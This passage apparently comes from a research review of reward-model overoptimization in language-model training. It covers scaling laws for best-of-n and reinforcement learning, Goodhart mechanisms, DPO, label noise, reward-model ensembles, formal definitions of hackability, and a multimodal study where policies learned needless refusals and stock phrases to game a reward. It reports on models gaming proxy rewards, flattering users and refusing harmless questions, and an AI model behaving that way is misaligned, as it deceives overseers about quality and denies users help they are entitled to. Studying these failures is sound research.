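The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward climbs, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to decline. Earlier formulas used $\beta$ for the optimization pressure, which is a different quantity.

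Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, and its predictions held up to 60,000. Their law for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the starting policy, so it can't be right very close to that point. They kept it because a variant with a finite slope there extrapolated substantially worse.

Both curves peak where their slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

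$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad \text{with gold reward } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. It reaches zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad \text{with gold reward } \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The following table uses invented coefficients to show what happens when $\beta$ halves and $\alpha$ stays the same.

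| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.125 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 |

With best-of-n, halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Reaching 4 nats takes only about 147 draws, but reaching 16 takes about 24 million. A somewhat better reward model can therefore put the peak beyond any number of draws that a developer would pay for, in which case nobody would see the decline that the law still predicts.

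The effect is larger in reinforcement learning because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. If a developer stops training at 100 nats, where $d$ is 10, the gold reward with $\beta = 0.5$ has fallen to −1.5, well below that of the starting policy. With $\beta = 0.25$ it is 4.2 and still rising, so a run that ends without a decline may have ended before its peak.

KL divergence also grows at very different rates under the two methods. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ten nats is a lot of optimization for best-of-n but rather little for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning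 reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

**Reward-model size** had the clearest effect. With the policy and data held constant, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ fell as size increased. With a larger proxy, gold reward therefore rose no faster at first but kept rising through more optimization before it declined. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a given size, and it showed no threshold size at which overoptimization stopped.

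More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than guessing. A reward model that guesses has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, on held-out comparisons, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Going through the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Repeating the same correct labels did not give the proxies the information they lacked. Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to pass the threshold, which surprised the researchers and contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

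They also suspected that a proxy's size and training data affect how well it withstands optimization only by changing its held-out loss, so two proxies with the same loss would withstand it equally well. Their results weakly supported this.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found little sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far the policy exploits the proxy, was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about larger policies, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

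The usual safeguard against overoptimization is the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in their other experiments. Switching it on raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, much as stopping the training early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the experiment with some wrong labels. They found that a strong enough penalty eliminated the decline in the gold score for a single reward model, but significantly reduced final performance.

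Developers can also collect **new labels** as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. After $k$ rounds that each cover a distance of $d/k$,

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, since each round can stop at its own peak before the next begins. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds would raise the best gold reward from 1.4 to 5.4. They did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula still suggests that the choice of responses to label matters, as well as the accuracy of the labels.

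### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished several ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues later compared their own curves with each.

The simplest is *regressional Goodhart*. Let the proxy score $\hat X$ be the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. A response with a very high proxy score probably owes part of it to luck, so its gold reward will tend to be lower than the score suggests. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward is

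$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose both averages are zero, the gold reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, so the fraction is 0.8. A response with a proxy score of 1 then has an expected gold reward of 0.8, a score of 3 corresponds to 2.4, and a score of 5 to 4. The shortfall grows from 0.2 to 1, but the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score. Noisier scores would only make it rise more slowly. If the noise had variance 4, the fraction would be 0.2, and a proxy score of 5 would still correspond to a higher expected gold reward than a score of 3.

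Regressional Goodhart can therefore explain why the gold reward lags behind the proxy, but it cannot by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise in their proxies breaks the formula's assumptions or something else is happening too.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, the responses with the highest scores are mostly ordinary ones whose quality has been greatly overestimated. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings average quality back to where it started, even if the errors are independent of quality. With independent, light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty raises quality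 without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and found only strings that a language model would almost never write. A policy that used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its responses would move more than 13 nats from its starting point but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Extreme errors of this kind are therefore unlikely to cause the declines in ordinary reward models, although nobody has run the same test on Gao and colleagues' proxies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that real errors violate the assumption of independence.

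This agrees with *extremal Goodhart*, the explanation that Gao and colleagues favor. Optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the training comparisons, where the patterns that the proxy learned may no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and past some length they get worse. Gao and colleagues had seen overlong answers in other experiments. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to such failures and interpret the fall in $\beta$ for larger proxies as greater robustness. Both claims are interpretations of the curves, since Gao and colleagues did not examine what the optimized responses had in common.

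A toy case from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, makes the mechanism visible without any noise. Rank all responses by proxy score, from $x = 0$ for the lowest to $x = 1$ for the highest, and let the true quality be proportional to $x^{12}(1 - x)$, scaled so that the best response has quality 1. Quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The average quality under best-of-n is

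$$\frac{n}{C\,(n+12)(n+13)}, \qquad C \approx 0.0294$$

The average is 0.19 with a single draw, peaks at 0.68 with 12 draws, and then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. The proxy misorders two responses only when at least one of them is in the top 8%. The best of 100 draws is almost always in that region, while a single random draw seldom is. Only about one random pair in 170 compares two responses from that region, so even a large set of perfectly labeled comparisons might contain little evidence about it.

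Gao and colleagues did not expect the policies in their experiment to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models were too weak. They caution that their laws may not hold for models that can.

### Training without a separate reward model

If the problem lies in the reward model, training without one might avoid it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods do this. They use the formula for the optimal policy in reverse, to find the reward that any given policy implies. The implied reward is higher for responses that the policy makes more probable than the starting model did. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict the raters' choices.

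Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, performance peaked about a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, but the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

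Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't confirm the exact formula.

The decline persists without a separate reward model because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the DPO objective constrains only the responses in the dataset. Suppose that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt each start with a probability of 10%. Training might reduce the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred response is now five times as probable as the other, which fits the label, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared, and the objective does not determine which ones.

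The researchers showed this with a small artificial task and a single comparison. All three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Since there was only one label, conflicting or mistaken labels can't have been the cause.

The summarization results are weaker evidence on this point because people made the comparisons, so rater errors may have contributed to the decline. Length also contributed, and the smallest model relied on it most, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have worsened it. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward on the raters' comparisons was almost unrelated to the quality of the resulting summaries.

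### Labels with and without noise

Gao and colleagues' labels are cleaner than any that developers can buy. Coste and colleagues note that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time. They rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and added a condition in which 25% of the labels were wrong. They were testing whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimization, but their design also allows a comparison of clean and noisy labels.

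In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, once with correct labels and once with a random 25% of the labels wrong. They repeated each run with four random seeds. The proxies then selected from up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold reward still rose and then fell in some of the runs with correct labels, and this pattern was more pronounced with wrong labels.

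Noise therefore makes overoptimization worse but isn't necessary for it. But the results were less regular than Gao and colleagues' curves. Some proxies made the responses worse from the first few draws. With noisy labels, the gold reward sometimes stalled or fell and then recovered at large $n$, which neither law can fit. These proxies were also far smaller than the policy whose responses they scored.

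Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Under their assumptions, the expected gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. Despite the theorem's title, this allows for steady improvement. Whether the gold reward declines depends on how the proxy ranks the best and worst of its high-scoring responses, and correct training labels do not determine that ranking.

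*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter proxy reward model twice, once with 30% of the labels flipped and once with none flipped, and optimized a policy against each with PPO. The gold score, which came from a separate reward model, fell late in training with the flipped labels but kept rising to the end with the unflipped ones. This result could be read as evidence that clean labels prevent overoptimization.

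But "clean" here seems to mean only that nobody had flipped labels on purpose. The comparisons came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which Zhang and colleagues put the share of unreliable preferences at about 20 to 30%. If the gold score can rise throughout training on labels like these, its rise can't be due to a lack of errors. The policy trained against the noisy proxy also moved further from its starting point, so the two runs did not undergo the same amount of optimization. A simple explanation, based on Gao and colleagues' laws, is that fewer wrong labels produced a better proxy, and training ended before the gold score peaked.

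In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise lowered the gold reward for every algorithm tested, including behavior-supported regularization, which is designed to resist overoptimization by discouraging responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Together these experiments suggest that better labels help but don't eliminate overoptimization.

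### The gold model as judge

All the gold scores in these experiments come from reward models, which have flaws of their own. From 30,000 sampled answers to the riddle, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked one about a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counts the pothole as the better answer, though few people would agree.

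Gao and colleagues list several reasons why their setting might not carry over to human raters, including the similarity between their reward models. Their proxies and gold model all come from the GPT-3 family, so the gold model may be easier for a proxy to predict than people are. The experiment would also miss any error the two models share, because both would score the same bad response highly. For both reasons, it may underestimate overoptimization.

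The rise and fall has appeared with more than one gold model, and also with human raters. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in a second setting, where models answer questions with the help of web pages. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same pattern for PPO with models from another family, OPT, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. In the study of behavior-supported regularization, people rated responses from a policy trained with ordinary PPO. They found an improvement after 79 training steps and a severe decline by step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising.

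The decline in gold score does not show whether the optimized policies became more sycophantic. The gold score is a single number, and Gao and colleagues did not count how often the policies agreed with false claims, padded their answers or strayed off topic, any of which could lower it. Sycophancy could also increase while the gold score was still rising. The gold model was trained on human comparisons, and if those raters favored agreement, it may give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Greater sycophancy would then be measured as an improvement.

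## Larger and more accurate reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall in gold reward, but the researchers found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and test it on newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them and had the gold model choose the better response in each pair. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

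### How much reward the data can support

Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on how far any policy can raise the average gold reward above that of the starting policy:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among responses. If all responses were equally good, $\sigma$ would be zero and there would be nothing to gain. $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, in nats, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The probability that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt is $p$, which represents how much comparisons on one prompt help with another.

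The logarithm comes from a selection problem. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, even if the best draw can be identified with certainty. The added 1 covers prompts for which no compared response is suitable. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit because the gain is restricted both by how far the policy moves and by how much information the data contains.

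Suppose $p = 1$ and nothing limits how far the policy can move. With 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 12.2 and the ceiling is $4.94\sigma$. With 1,000,000, they are 14.5 and $5.39\sigma$, so ten times as many labels raise the ceiling by about 9%. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, the ceilings are lower, $3.26\sigma$ and $3.90\sigma$, and the tenfold increase raises the ceiling by 20%. If the policy can move only 8 nats, about as far as choosing the best of 8,192 responses moves it, the ceiling at $p = 1$ is $4\sigma$ in both cases, and the extra labels don't raise it.

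To test the formula, the researchers used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten data sizes. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two fits. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse, explaining 80% and 57%. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support any exact curve.

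The proof assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the starting policy's choices do not depend on them. Gold scores were skewed toward low values for all four prompts the researchers inspected, so the law fits somewhat better than its assumptions suggest. The researchers tested best-of-n and an idealized form of the optimal policy, both of which reweight existing responses, but did not train a policy.

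The formula doesn't include label accuracy. Aouad and colleagues prove the same ceiling for labels with Bradley–Terry noise, because even a perfectly reliable comparison carries no information about responses it doesn't include. When they drew noisy labels, 33.6% of which contradicted the gold scores, the peaks still grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though the line explained slightly less of the variation (95 to 96%).

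The ceiling limits average gold reward and does not directly show how often a policy games its reward. A policy could come close to the ceiling while flattering some users if its other answers were good enough, and it could fall far short without flattering anyone.

The proof helps explain why gold reward can *fall*. The proof's proxy gives each response its expected gold reward, given all the comparisons, and a response that nobody compared gets the average score. Under the proof's assumptions, this proxy's average score equals the average gold reward for every policy, so optimizing it harder can't lower gold reward. Missing data alone therefore explains why gold reward levels off, but for it to fall, the reward model must also overrate responses unlike those it was trained on, as in extremal Goodhart.

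### High accuracy and bad behavior

A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. That share is measured on a particular set of pairs, but optimization doesn't sample from that set. It moves toward whichever responses score highest, including any that the reward model mistakenly overrates.

Suppose a policy can give 1,000 responses, all equally likely, and a reward model scores the worst one highest but ranks the other 999 correctly. Only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs are in the wrong order, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.8%. The highest-scoring of 10 draws is the worst response about 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws is the worst response 63% of the time. A policy that fully maximizes the score always gives the worst response, so its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best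 available policy, is as large as possible. Low average error guarantees low regret only if the error is too small to allow even one such misranked response.

More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the starting policy's responses are bad but get the top score, a policy has to move $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ nats to give only those responses. This is 6.9 nats when the share is one in a thousand and 9.2 when it is one in ten thousand. Making such errors ten times rarer therefore adds just 2.3 nats of safe optimization, so this margin also grows only logarithmically.

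The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty, which should discourage exploiting rare errors, can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. They raise the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score. Suppose the starting policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. With $c = 1$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the change produces a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. The other 99.9% of responses stay the same, so true quality hardly changes. At higher thresholds, the divergence falls toward zero. If the probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the divergence stays near 1 nat however high the threshold.

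Bounding the reward prevents this, but the bound itself introduces an error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

Light tails are not sufficient either, because the guarantee that Kwa and colleagues prove for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. They describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but adds mean-zero noise to the scores of middling ones. Very high scores then go almost entirely to middling responses that got a large positive error, so strong selection picks middling responses even though the reward model has no bias in the usual sense.

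### A standard that no learned reward meets

How accurate must a reward be for optimization to be safe by whatever route training takes? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal answer. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

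where $J$ is the expected reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

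Even the safer proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine days in ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy favors the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot may use any randomized policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant and so gives training nothing to follow. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

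Language models sample their responses at random, so a proxy reward can rank every *response* correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The proxy puts them in the right order, so its accuracy is 100%. But a policy that always gives the middle response has a proxy score of 9 and a true reward of 1, while a policy that gives the best and worst responses equally often averages 5 on both.

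Training doesn't take arbitrary routes, however. For the optimal policy described earlier, the true reward changes with the pressure $\beta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r^*, \tilde r)$$

If both rewards rank responses in the same order, this covariance can't be negative, so more pressure never lowers the true reward. A perfect ranking is safe along this path, though not along every path. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the misranked policy, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training in a controlled setting and validating the policy before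 deployment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability clearly too restrictive and proposes a weaker test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the model before feedback training. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy then earns less true reward than the reference policy. This matches the ordinary idea of hacking, in which optimization breaks a reasonable proxy. But under this definition, a model can exploit many loopholes without counting as hacking if it improves enough elsewhere.

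### Combining several reward models

If one reward model overrates a response, another may not. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

With a quarter of the labels wrong, choosing responses by the average score of several 44-million-parameter reward models still led to overoptimization in best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Choosing by the lowest score, or penalizing disagreement among the models, led to none. Under PPO, these two methods reduced the decline in gold reward, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a strong KL penalty, which significantly reduced performance. At every KL penalty strength, the two methods' final gold reward was at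 least as high as the single model's.

The benefit of using several reward models depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates one bad response in a hundred, and training uses the lowest of their scores as the reward. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad response in ten billion, and a policy would have to reach a KL divergence of about 23 nats from its starting point to produce only such responses. If all five overrate the same responses, the required divergence is about 4.6 nats, the same as for one model.

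Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models share some errors but not others. Optimizing for one reward model did not necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text, generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for later training. Both kinds did better than a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because in several cases all the reward models in the ensemble had similar error patterns.

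Developers can avoid most of the computation an ensemble requires. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* put three small scoring layers on one shared network and got about the same gold reward as with three complete reward models, after one pass over the data instead of three. Since the layers share nearly the whole network, the three separate models were probably less diverse than one would expect of three models. *UMM-RM* (2025) goes further, with a reward model that merges several expert networks into one. It notes that approaches based on a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases.

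Those biases would also remain after a vote among several reward models. If raters favor flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to score flattery highly, and the agreement among the models will look like confidence.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, but the speed of training depends on how far apart it scores them. If a policy gives each of two responses half the time, reinforcement learning shifts it toward the higher-scoring one at a rate proportional to the gap between their scores. Learning is therefore 100 times slower with a gap of 0.02 than with a gap of 2, even though the accuracy is the same.

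Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop this into a theory of *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

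They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a far higher score than all the others. The proof is for simplified policies with a separate parameter for every response.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, whose scores they put on the same scale. A large reward model served as the ground truth. Some proxy reward models learned from comparisons of the policy's own responses, some from comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and some from a mixture of the two. One artificial reward model ranked all responses correctly but compressed the differences between their scores.

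| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first few passes over the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The last correlation is negative partly because the reward models included one built to be accurate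 but to raise the true reward slowly, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship can differ with other selections of models.

These results don't show that inaccurate rewards are better. When the researchers trained for longer, the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached the same true reward while moving less from the starting policy. With best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

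So a correct reward can leave much of the sycophancy in place simply because its margin is small. In the earlier example of a model that flatters half the time, cutting the frank answer's lead in reward from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of flattering answers at $\beta = 2$ from 12% to 45%. The reward model ranks the frank answer higher in both cases. Someone who measured only its accuracy would conclude that feedback error wasn't the cause, although a reward with a wider margin would have removed most of the flattery.

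The effect also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The least accurate one, which scored 65.4 on a standard benchmark where the top model scored 90.9, gave the most widely spread scores to every policy's responses. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but this did not carry over to the true reward.

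### Labels for the policy's own responses

The table also bears on another remedy, collecting new labels for the policy's current responses. Replacing the dataset's comparisons with comparisons of the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on the dataset from 76.2% to 63.0%. This change would have looked like a clear loss on a benchmark built from other models' responses. Yet Razin and colleagues found that the reward models that did well on the dataset and badly on the policy's own responses were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

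This experiment collected labels only once, from the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much repeated relabeling would help as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for repeated rounds that predicts large gains, but they didn't test it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses new feedback to correct a flawed proxy instead of replacing it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the policy that maximizes the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but the policy might still exploit errors that the repair missed without earning less true reward overall than the reference policy.

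### Rewards that check more of the task

More data and larger networks improve the estimate of a reward, but a reward can also be wrong because it leaves out something that matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much their rewards checked and compared each with a stronger judge. Their models were given questions about images and were supposed to answer the harmless ones and refuse the risky ones.

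The researchers wrote three scoring rules:

- The **outcome-only** reward considered whether the model had answered or refused, and how risky the question was. It deliberately favored refusal. On borderline questions it gave 2.0 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering.
- The **answer-aware** reward also gave credit for words that the response shared with a reference answer, and removed the bonus for refusing borderline questions.
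- The **evidence-aware** reward added credit for naming things in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the image description nor the reference answer.

A 235-billion-parameter model then classified each response as hacking or not. Hacking included needless refusals and stock phrases that ignored the question. The table gives the share of responses to clear-cut questions that the model classified as hacking. The sizes listed are those of the policies, since the rewards were fixed rules.

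| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer reduced hacking at every model size. Larger policies also hacked less, but this may partly reflect greater competence, since the judge would also count a weak model's irrelevant answer as hacking. Including borderline questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and 30.6% under the answer-aware reward.

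To assess how much of this hacking came from training, Yao and colleagues looked at responses that scored higher on the training reward than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. In several settings, including the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, hacking was more common among these responses than among all responses. They conclude that training actively created failures. The measure is suggestive but not decisive, because it is based only on the later response. If a model needlessly refused before training and then refused in words that scored higher, the second refusal would count as a new failure.

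Directly comparing responses from before and after training gives stronger evidence. With the faulty outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers scored lower with the judge after training than before. With the better, answer-aware reward, 26.4% scored lower, and the average score rose slightly, by 0.22 points out of 10.

The evidence-aware reward involved the most checking but did worse than the answer-aware one at every size. Its check compared words, so a model could pass by listing objects in the picture without using them to answer. Yao and colleagues then tried a version on questions about charts in which a large model judged whether the response relied on the image, and adding the evidence check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the opposite results to the reliability of the check. But the tasks also differed, and the same model supplied the training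 reward and served as their standard of correctness, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge rewards.

The optimization method also affected how much harm a bad reward did. In a stress test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for most other responses. The 8B models' hacking rates ranged from 45.5% to about two thirds, depending on which of three reinforcement learning algorithms trained them. The reward was equally wrong in every run, so its error alone doesn't determine the amount of gaming.

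### Errors that remain at scale

More comparisons reduce estimation errors and average out random labeling mistakes, but slowly. In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, each further gain requires a multiple of the data already collected, and somewhat stronger optimization makes rare overrated responses dangerous again. Ensembles of reward models reduce the errors that their members don't share.

Neither more data nor a larger reward model corrects a bias that the raters share. The model would learn that bias more exactly, and its accuracy on held-out choices by the same raters might well go up.

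Scale also does not supply information that the reward leaves out. The outcome-only reward in the multimodal study never compared a response with the right answer, so more examples scored by the same rule could not have taught a model to prefer correct answers. Yao and colleagues could add that comparison because they had reference answers. Where nobody can write a reliable reference answer, a larger reward model has no better labels to learn from.

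## Gaming on automatically graded tasks after the graders are repaired

Automatically graded tasks come closest to a direct test of whether gaming stops when the errors are removed. Because these tasks involve no rater or reward model, people can often find the flaw in the grader or the task environment, fix it and retrain the model.

### How often graders err

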